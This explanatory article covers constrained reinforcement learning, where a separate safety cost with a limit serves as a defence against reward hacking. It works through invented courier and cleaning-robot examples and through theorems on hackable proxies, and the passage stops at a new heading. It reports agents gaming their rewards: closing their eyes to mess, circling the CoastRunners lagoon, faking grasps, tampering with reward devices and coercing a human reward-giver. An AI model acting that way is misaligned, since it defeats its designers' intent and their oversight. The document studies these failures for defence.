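# Separating reward from safety costs in learned agents as a defence against reward hacking

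## Reward hacking, side effects and the idea of a separate safety cost

Separating reward from safety cost means training an artificial agent with two scores instead of the usual one. The reward measures how well the agent does its task. The cost measures harm or rule-breaking, and the designer sets a limit on it. Training then looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within that limit. This is attractive because an agent trained on a single mixed score can still do harm whenever the task reward outweighs the penalty. Some researchers present such constraints as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in ways its designers did not want. Whether they are right depends on the meaning of the term, which writers have used for two rather different failures.

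### Learning from a single score

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. At each step the world is in some *state* (where the robot stands, where the messes are) and the agent takes an *action* (turn left, start mopping). The world moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and this is the thing that training adjusts. Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

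return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The world and the policy are both partly random, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs. Training tries to maximise the average of these returns, called the *expected return*.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate this with a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it, so the reward combines task progress and harm in one number. Anything else the designer cares about has to be included in that number too, usually through a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

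### Two ways to write the wrong objective

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the vocabulary that most later work starts from. It deals with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. Three of the problems concern objectives that are impractical to check often, dangerous exploration during learning, and conditions unlike those of training. The other two, side effects and reward hacking, arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective.

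A *side effect* is harm to something that the reward doesn't account for. Suppose the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since the straight path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. Even a tiny advantage for the task is enough to cause a large disruption. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in an office, including electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible.

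In *reward hacking*, the agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the robot is rewarded when it sees no mess in the office, it can close its eyes, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would tell it about new messes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it can make messes to clean up. Breaking the vase was different because the robot did move the box and was correctly rewarded for it. A robot that closes its eyes is rewarded even though the office is still dirty.

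### Where reward hacking comes from

Amodei and colleagues argue that these failures have general causes and are more than slips by individual designers. They name six sources.

The robot closing its eyes is an example of *partially observed goals*. Its task is to bring the outside world into a certain condition, but it can confirm that condition only through imperfect sensors, so the designer bases the reward on the sensor readings. In principle, some reward defined in terms of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it tends to involve long-term dependencies too complicated for anyone to use.

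*Complicated systems* give an agent more ways to hack its reward, for the same reason that longer programs have more bugs. For example, a player can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario. *Abstract rewards* refer to concepts that a neural network has to learn from examples, and such networks can give wildly wrong answers on unusual inputs. If a learned reward has absurdly high values in even one direction, an agent that finds that direction can exploit it.

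*Goodhart's law* is the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may normally correlate with its success, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. In a *feedback loop*, part of the objective reinforces itself. For example, an algorithm that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which ones are useful. *Environmental embedding* means that a physical device has to compute the reward. An agent that can act widely enough could tamper with the device and give itself any score, which is known as wireheading. Amodei and colleagues consider this problem particularly hard to avoid, and particularly worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

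Most of these examples were thought experiments, but there are real ones too. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners from the in-game score. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Another agent was trained to grasp objects with a claw while people judged its success on a screen. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The goal was partially observed because people could judge the grasp only by what they saw on the screen, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

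### The remedies of 2016

Amodei and colleagues suggest ten remedies, which they call preliminary. Four of them change the reward:

- a reward function that acts as an adversary and searches for situations that the agent rates highly and a person would rate low;
- a reward learned in advance and then frozen, out of the agent's reach;
- training that hardens learned rewards against inputs built to fool them;
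- reward for the future states that the agent's plan leads to, so that a plan to overwrite the reward counts against it.

Another four deal with the agent or its surroundings. Designers can hide from the agent how its reward is generated, steer its optimisation away from chosen variables, isolate and verify the software, or plant weaknesses as trip wires that raise an alarm if the agent exploits them.

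The two that remain, multiple rewards and reward capping, look most like a separate cost. *Multiple rewards* means measuring the same objective in several ways and combining the results, for instance by taking the average or the minimum. If an office-cleaning robot is rewarded according to the worse of two reports, one from its own camera and one from a camera on the ceiling, it gains nothing by switching off its own. It could still fool both cameras by throwing a sheet over the mess, and Amodei and colleagues concede that some bad behaviours will affect all the rewards together. A separate cost measures something different from the reward, such as broken vases when the reward measures clean floors, and the designer never combines the two into one number.

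*Reward capping* limits the reward an agent can receive, whereas a cost limit caps harm. Capping the reward removes the incentive to pursue strategies that have a small chance of an enormous payoff. It doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing mess, because a robot that sees no mess collects an ordinary full score. Choosing the right cap can also be tricky, since the designer may have to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step.

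None of the ten remedies is a separate cost with a limit, but the paper comes close to that idea in its discussion of side effects. It suggests there that the designer should have written an objective closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It also raises the possibility of giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, and proposes learning the side-effect part of the objective with separate parameters from the task part, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture. Under safe exploration, the paper mentions earlier work that uses separate safety and performance functions and tries to obey constraints on the safety function with high probability. So in 2016 the idea already existed in outline as a remedy for harm that the reward leaves out, but the paper does not offer it as a remedy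 for a reward that the agent can game.

### How the term came to cover harm as well

By 2020, even researchers working on constraints used "reward hacking" in two senses. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it in the 2016 sense, with the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an agent that breaks a safety constraint because doing so increases its reward. Its example is the difficulty of tuning a reward to strike the "correct" trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency. There, the gain in battery efficiency is real and correctly measured, and the problem is how the reward weighs it against the pedestrian's life.

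One test task allows both reward hacking and unsafe side effects. An agent earns reward for picking up messes in a space with obstacles. When it hits an obstacle, which is unsafe, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes replace it, giving the agent more chances to earn reward. An ordinary learning agent took a median of 3,819 unsafe actions in training, while an agent with a verified safety check on every action took none. Both agents did the task badly, and the unsafe one finished with slightly less reward (−0.25 against −0.225), so the 3,819 figure is not a count of successful reward hacks.

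Judging from the definitions, I think the term "reward hacking" is used more widely partly because later writers define it relative to a "true" reward.

 

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for instance, starts from a true, unobserved objective that captures what developers actually want, and says reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy but degrades that objective. If the true objective includes everything the designer wants, it includes keeping the vase intact. A robot that breaks the vase to clean faster then raises the proxy but degrades the true objective, so the 2016 example of a side effect counts as a kind of reward hacking under this definition.

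Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) show the shift in practice in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and tested whether agents trained on them did worse on the true reward. One proxy left out the political cost of pandemic rules, and another left out the expense of a patient's treatment. Both would have counted as side effects in 2016, and both lowered the true reward. They also describe *misweighting*, in which the proxy includes everything that matters but gives one factor too little weight, such as a traffic reward that gives too small a penalty for the acceleration that causes carbon emissions.

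Pan and colleagues' results suggest that under-penalising a harm does not always lower the true reward. In their summary, only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered it, the one that under-penalised lane changes, compared with four of the five proxies that measured the wrong thing or measured over too small an area. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rate, however, and the summary is incomplete, because the true reward also fell when they trained the Atari agent for longer on a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement.

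"Reward hacking" is now commonly used in the wide sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of an agent that is rewarded for stock-market profits and makes them through illegal manipulation. The profits are real, but the reward doesn't account for the law-breaking. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit a constraint the designer left implicit, such as the hide-and-seek players that took a wall and ran away with it endlessly because the playground had no boundary. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists four mechanisms that are all called reward hacking, ranging from exploiting a learned reward to neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against combining them into a single rate.

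Using separate names for two kinds of failure helps when choosing a defence. *Reward hacking* is best kept for its 2016 sense, in which the agent scores well on the written reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the other failure, *trading harm for reward*, the agent really does the task but causes harm along the way because the reward penalises that harm too little or not at all. Side effects are the cases with no penalty. The obstacle task of Hunt and colleagues shows that one action can be both reward hacking and trading harm for reward.

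### Cost, limit and the constrained problem

A *cost* is a number that the agent receives at each step alongside the reward. For the cleaning robot, it might be 1 whenever a vase breaks and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected cost is its total cost over a run, averaged over runs, just as its expected return is its average total reward. The *cost limit*, written d, is the highest expected cost the designer will allow. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for broken vases, one for wet sockets and one for collisions with people.

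The formal name for the resulting problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the states, actions and rewards above, with the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds the costs and their limits. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

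maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is its expected total of the i-th cost, and dᵢ is the limit a person sets on that cost. A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies all k inequalities. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If the limits are too strict for any policy to meet, there is no solution.

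Ray and colleagues credit the framework to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The book grew out of engineering problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Altman's approach is to minimise one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others. He calls the main objective a cost too, whereas safety researchers made it a reward to maximise and used "cost" to mean harm. Ray and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who also worked on the 2016 paper, proposed the framework as the standard way to write safety requirements for learning agents because they thought these requirements should be separate from the measure of task performance.

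The following example applies the formula to the cleaning robot, using invented figures. A shift has 100 time steps. The robot earns one point for each step at which its camera detects no mess, and the designer allows an average of 0.1 broken vases per shift.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected vases broken | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fast, straight through the room | 90 | 0.5 | No |
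| Clean carefully, steering round the vases | 80 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Stand still with the camera on | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Stand still with the camera off | 100 | 0 | Yes |

If the camera always stays on, the limit rules out the fast policy, however many points speed is worth, and the careful policy is the best one allowed. Once the robot can switch the camera off, the best feasible policy is to do that and clean nothing, because it breaks no vases and earns the maximum score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) makes the general point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack a reward that fails to capture the true objective. The designer could add a second cost for time spent with the camera off, but would first have to foresee that the robot might switch it off.

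## Why a cost limit behaves differently from a penalty in the reward

A fixed penalty sets how much reward an agent loses for each unit of harm, while a cost limit caps the amount of harm without fixing that rate. A small example with invented figures shows why this difference matters.

### A courier with two ways to drive

A courier agent makes delivery rounds. Each round is one *episode*, a run from start to finish. The reward is the pay for the round, and the cost is the number of traffic violations. The courier can drive carefully, which earns 10 with no violations, or recklessly, which earns 16 with four violations.

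With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses a weight before training, and the score for a round is the reward minus that weight times the cost.

| Round | Reward | Cost | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reckless | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Careful, pay doubled | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reckless, pay doubled | 32 | 4 | 28 | 24 |

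A penalty of 1 per violation is too low, because reckless driving still scores 12 and careful driving scores 10. A penalty of 2 makes careful driving the better choice, since reckless driving then scores only 8. The break-even penalty is 1.5, because reckless driving brings 6 more in pay and four more violations. If the pay doubles, the break-even penalty doubles too, and a penalty of 2 is no longer enough. Reckless driving now scores 24 and careful driving 20, even though the roads are no more dangerous and the safety settings are the same. Recording the same pay in a unit half the size would have the same effect, because it also doubles every reward.

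Suppose the designer instead limits the expected cost to 1, which allows an average of one violation per round. If the courier drives recklessly in a share p of its rounds, its expected cost is 4p and its expected return is 10 + 6p. The return grows with p, so the best policy uses the largest p that the limit allows, which is one quarter, and the courier earns 11.5 on average. After the pay doubles, the return is 20 + 12p. The largest permitted p is still one quarter, so the courier earns 23 on average and still commits an average of one violation per round.

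Many training methods enforce such a limit with a *multiplier*, written λ, which is a weight on the cost. It acts like a penalty, except that training raises it when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Its correct value here is the break-even price, so when the pay doubles, λ has to rise from 1.5 to 3, and training makes that change without anyone having to notice and retune it. The courier still drives recklessly in one round out of four, which a limit on an average permits but some other kinds of limit would not.

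### Adding an exploit

Suppose the payment software has a fault and pays 1,000 for any round in which the courier crosses a certain pedestrian square. Crossing the square delivers no parcels, so collecting this payment is reward hacking. The crossing also counts as four violations.

With the fixed penalty of 2 and the original pay, the exploit scores 992 and careful driving scores 10, so the courier crosses the square in every round. Only a penalty above 247.5 would stop the exploit. A designer who believed the courier could earn at most 16 in a round would have had no reason to set the penalty that high.

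With the limit, the courier can cross the square in at most a quarter of its rounds, even if the fault gives a reward of a million. However, the fault still inflates the courier's average return, which rises to 257.5, including 250 from the fault. The courier also stops using its allowance for fast deliveries, because the exploit yields far more reward per violation.

How much the limit restrains an exploit therefore depends on how many violations the exploit causes. If an exploit causes k violations per round, the courier can use it in at most d/k of its rounds, where d is the limit. An exploit that causes one violation or fewer fits inside the limit every time. If the fault gives a reward of 1,000 for scanning the same parcel twice at the depot, which breaks no traffic rule, neither the penalty nor the limit restrains the exploit. The same was true of the cleaning robot that switched off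 its camera.

### Why no reward can buy a breach

The two designs set the agent different problems. With J(π) and C(π) as before and w for the fixed penalty, they are:

fixed penalty: maximise J(π) − w·C(π)

limit: maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Take two policies A and B, where B causes more harm. The penalised score favours B as soon as

J(B) − J(A) > w·(C(B) − C(A))

Once the designer has chosen w, the right-hand side is fixed. The left-hand side grows with the reward, so whatever the penalty for the extra harm, a large enough reward will outweigh it.

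Ray and colleagues define the set of feasible policies under a cost limit by the costs and their thresholds alone. Changing the reward can therefore change which feasible policy is best, but it can't make an infeasible policy feasible. An exact solution to the problem stays within the limit whatever the reward, although a policy that is only partly optimised may still exceed it.

The agent will, however, use as much of its allowance as it can profit from. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) includes a proof of this for a problem with one limit. If at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, there is an optimal multiplier λ* for which

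λ*·(C(π*) − d) = 0

where π* is the best feasible policy. One of the two factors must be zero. Either the multiplier is zero, in which case the limit isn't costing the agent any reward, or the policy's cost is exactly equal to the limit. The courier's multiplier is 1.5, so it commits its full average of one violation per round.

A second result in the same appendix is that no policy can earn more than the best feasible one by more than λ* times the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Driving recklessly in every round exceeds the courier's limit by 3 and earns 16, which is 4.5, or 1.5 × 3, more than the best feasible 11.5. The multiplier therefore measures the reward lost to the limit, per unit of cost. If the designer raised the limit from 1 to 2, the courier could drive recklessly in half its rounds and would earn 13, again 1.5 more. In the exploit case the optimal multiplier jumps to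 247.5, which would give a designer good reason to look for a fault in the reward.

### Choosing an outcome instead of a trade-off

Ray and colleagues argued for limits mainly on practical grounds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their paper, gives an example much like the courier, in which a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may accept many collisions because reckless driving earns more, even after the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

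The paper puts the difficulty more formally, saying there is "no invertible map", at least none that a designer could check before training, from the desired level of safety to the correct penalty. In the courier example, every penalty below 1.5 gives four violations per round and every penalty above 1.5 gives none, so a designer who will accept an average of one violation can't work backwards from that figure to a penalty. The courier is also an unusually easy case, because its designer knows the reward and cost of every policy. In a real task, finding out which policies are possible is most of the work of training.

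Experiments show the same abrupt change. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred massive costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A workable penalty may lie between 1 and 5, but these results don't show where.

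Separate evidence comes from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), who were interested in video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 percent of the time, keep off lava 99 percent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty, tried seven sizes from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

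| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | Every penalty met the requirement, and many also gave good performance |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two runs met both requirements and performed well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No run met all three and performed well |

In the first row, almost any penalty works because looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal. Choosing a penalty becomes difficult when a requirement interferes with the task, as keeping off the lava did, and the difficulty grows quickly because the designer has to choose the penalties jointly. A grid of seven values is coarse, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help somewhat.

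Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same case for deep learning in general in *Position*. In one of their examples, a neural network may keep at most half of its connections. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it, while a method that works with the limit directly can solve the problem in one run.

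In another example, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. Of these six, the penalty that came closest to the limit produced a classifier with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for one trained to meet the limit exactly. An excessive penalty therefore also reduces performance, as it does for the courier, which earns 10 with a penalty of 2 and 11.5 with the limit. Ramirez and colleagues add that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty.

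A limit can be hard to choose. Roy and colleagues cite earlier researchers who first had to train an agent with no constraints to learn what range of costs was typical. They instead use costs that are 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise, so the limit becomes a frequency, such as standing in lava 1 percent of the time. A person can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing anything about the reward. A penalty can't be judged this way because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, it has no meaning on its own and only weighs one quantity against others that may be in different units.

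### Further arguments from 2019 and a criticism

Another problem with fixed penalties, which the 2019 paper also raises, is that they take no account of safety during training. A penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training may still be wrong earlier on. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give one reason in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, which is that an agent's incentive to incur costs can change as it gets better at earning reward. Suppose the courier is clumsy at first, so that reckless driving earns only 11 instead of 16. A penalty of 0.25 is then enough to remove the incentive to drive recklessly. Once the courier has learned to drive fast, the necessary penalty is six times as high, although the designer hasn't changed the reward.

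Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because other people can check whether it is met and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but the change can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a language model is supposed to produce no unsafe responses. If it is trained with a penalty, it may produce a few in return for slightly more helpful answers, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

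Critics had objected that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, since a designer can get the cost wrong as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent costs with the same techniques they use to teach it rewards. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes the safety part of the specification easier to learn and, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested for side effects, easier to reuse in other tasks. For example, the courier's count of traffic violations would still apply if it delivered hot meals instead of parcels. This is a good reason to write the two parts separately, but it doesn't help with a harm that the designer leaves out of both.

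A designer can measure task performance and safety separately without setting a limit. In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, for example, an agent has several scores, and the designer looks for a good compromise among them. Ray and colleagues consider this approach closely related to constrained reinforcement learning and think their case for separating task from safety applies to both. They prefer constraints because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

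That fits some costs better than others. A robot that keeps two metres away from people may be no safer at three. But if each of the courier's violations puts a pedestrian at risk, the first matters as much as the second, and a limit of 1 gives the courier no reason to avoid the first one, whereas a penalty discourages every violation.

### The objection that a fixed penalty would do the same

One mathematical objection is that when the multiplier has its correct value, the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem, so a designer could apparently set the penalty to that value and do without the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, connects this objection to Rich Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If the strong form of the hypothesis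 is right, a separate cost adds nothing.

The premise is correct, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) restates the theorem behind it. At the optimal multipliers, the best penalised value, with the limit counted in, equals the best constrained value. The courier's equivalent penalty is 1.5. But to find that number, the designer has to know how the world responds to the agent's actions, which is not normally known before training. The equivalent penalty also changes with the reward, rising to 3 when the pay doubles and to 247.5 when the exploit appears.

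Even a designer who knows the right penalty may not get the right behaviour from it. With a penalty of 1.5, careful driving scores 10, reckless driving scores 16 − 6 = 10, and every mixture of the two also scores 10. Driving recklessly in a quarter of rounds, which the limit permits, is one of the best policies, but so is driving recklessly in every round, which reaches four times the limit. Because the scores are equal, the penalty doesn't steer training towards a quarter.

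Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this can happen generally. Every solution of the constrained problem is optimal at the best multiplier, but other policies that break the limit may be equally good there. In their example, an agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of the first two, and as much of the rest as possible at the last. If the weights on the first two places are both below 1, the agent spends too little time there. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays permanently at the place with the highest weight. If both are 1, every place gives the same reward, and every policy is optimal.

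The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy. But if she played only rock, Bob could switch to paper and beat her, so her safe strategy is also to play each move a third of the time. The multiplier is in Bob's position and the courier is in Alice's. A courier that always drove recklessly would do well against a multiplier fixed at 1.5 but badly against one that could rise.

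Ties like these are probably common, because constrained problems often need randomness. A standard problem with one fixed reward always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but with a single limit, an optimal policy may have to be a random mixture of two such policies. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites this known result, and the courier illustrates it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a reward that depends only on states and actions, and stays the same over time, cannot express a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones.

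The objection is stronger when no mixture is needed. If the courier's limit is zero, every penalty above 1.5 gives the same careful driving as the limit does, and there is no tie to resolve. But the designer still has to find a high enough penalty, and a large enough rise in pay will still outweigh it.

A company might also refuse to let a courier choose at random when to drive recklessly. According to the blog post, random choices are hard to justify in many applications because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. Ruling them out undermines the objection's premise, since the theorem depends on allowing mixtures. Mixtures matter, Ramirez and colleagues explain, because on a plot of the best achievable performance against the level of harm, a fixed penalty can reach only the points where the curve touches its outer envelope, and it skips any point in a dip.

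Suppose the courier has a third option, brisk driving, which earns 11 with one violation. If the courier can't choose between options at random, brisk driving is the best policy within the limit of 1. But no fixed penalty makes it the best choice, because it scores at least as well as careful driving only if the penalty is 1 or less, and at least as well as reckless driving only if it is about 1.67 or more.

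## Deciding whether a separate cost fits the failure

A cost limit acts only on harm that the cost counts. Before building one, a designer can ask three questions about the bad behaviour:

1. Is the harm measured, meaning that some cost rises when it happens?
2. Does the harmful route earn more reward than the best harmless one?
3. Would the behaviour still be wrong if it did no measured harm?

Three examples from earlier sections give different answers.

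| Behaviour | Is the harm measured? | Does it earn more? | Still wrong without measured harm? | Effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier drives recklessly | Yes | Yes | No, it is just fast delivery | Caps the violations |
| A robot whose only cost is for hitting people breaks a vase | No | Yes | Yes, the vase is broken | None until the cost counts vases |
| A robot switches off its camera and cleans nothing | There is no harm | Yes | Yes, the floor is dirty | None |

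The last question matters most. If the answer is yes, the designer should ask what the remaining objection is. If it is to a harm that no cost covers, the designer can extend the cost to include it, and the case becomes like the courier's. If the objection is that the agent hasn't done its job, the reward is wrong and needs a different remedy.

If the harmful route earns no more reward than a harmless one, the agent may just be undertrained. A half-trained robot gains nothing from bumping into chairs, and more practice may cure it. In that case a safety limit reduces reward very little, because the best policy would stay within it anyway.

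Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from implicit constraints, though they call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. The remedies also differ, since designers have to revise a flawed reward, but they have to fix a bug or enforce the constraint when an agent violates an implicit one. One behaviour can also combine several failures, as the boat-racing agent's did.

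### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) first described that agent. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent circled in the lagoon, crashing as it went, and so scored 20 percent higher on average than human players and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

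The score didn't count the crashes, so they were unmeasured harm during training. Suppose the designer adds a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of zero. The agent has to stop hitting other boats, however many points the targets are worth, but it doesn't have to stop circling. DeepMind (2020) traces the circling to the reward for hitting targets, which made it the optimal policy. The new cost leaves that reward in place. If the agent can time its turns to miss the other boats, and the loop still scores more than racing does, its best feasible policy is a collision-free loop that never finishes the race. If the lagoon is too crowded for that, the limit will end the loop, but only because other boats happen to be in the way.

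OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, likewise observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that much more capable systems will tend to cause catastrophes when pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment. A cost limit would help against such a hack only to the extent that the cost measured the harm it caused.

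### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Taking safety out of the reward leaves a simpler reward that covers only the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) finds that a simpler reward is usually no harder to hack.

They call a proxy reward and the true reward *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

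so that moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The definition covers every pair of policies and makes no assumption about which ones training will visit, because nobody can predict that well.

The main result depends on a simple property of expected return. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if the return is. Then

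J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The return is the sum of the visit counts F, each multiplied by a fixed reward R. The policy determines only the counts, so the return is *linear* in them. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its visit counts are the average of the two policies' counts, and its expected return under any reward function is the average of their expected returns.

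For example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and leaves out the kitchen.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, then clean the attic or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

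Skalse and colleagues use this proxy as an example of an unhackable one, for a robot that makes a definite choice about each room. The proxy gives some unequal options the same score, such as cleaning the kitchen and cleaning nothing, but it never scores the worse option higher. It does once the robot can toss a coin. The proxy then scores the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen, by 0.5 to 0, while the owner prefers the clean kitchen, by 1 to 0.5.

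The same trick works on any two policies that have equal proxy returns but different true returns. Mixing a small share of a policy with a higher proxy return into the worse of the two raises its proxy return above the other's, but hardly changes its true return, which is still lower. If no policy has a higher proxy return, mixing one with a lower proxy return into the better policy has the same effect. The trick fails only if every policy has the same proxy return. It also works with the two rewards swapped.

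Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract omits the condition that the rankings differ, but the theorem includes it. Doubling every reward, for example, gives an unhackable proxy because the ranking of policies stays the same.

An agent that tosses a coin at the start of a run must remember the result, but Skalse and colleagues also prove the theorem, with more work, for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The theorem also holds if the designer considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives it from a more general theory that also covers agents that plan with a faulty model of the world.

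The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, because there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. But a designer can't work out how to find such a proxy just from knowing that it exists.

### What the theorem means for the remaining reward

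Skalse and colleagues apply their theorem to a designer who hopes to specify a narrow task without encouraging behaviour that conflicts with broader values. They conclude that the narrow reward and the broad one will invariably be hackable. They mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to relying on a reward alone. They also suggest that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or limiting how hard training optimises.

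The mixing argument still applies to the policies that a cost limit allows. Expected cost is linear in the visit counts too, so a mixture of two feasible policies is also feasible. Within the limit, the task reward is therefore unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, or if it ranks the feasible policies exactly as the designer would.

The limit still makes the reward easier to specify. A reward for clean floors no longer has to rank policies that break too many vases, because the limit excludes them. It must still rank a clean kitchen correctly against a clean attic. If the designer prefers no broken vases to the few that the limit permits, the floor reward won't reflect that preference.

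The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict that a particular agent will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, including ones that training is very unlikely to find, such as one that depends on a dishwashing robot solving climate change while neglecting the dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't show whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial or detrimental, so the agent's actual behaviour still has to be examined.

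### Safety tasks rebuilt for language models

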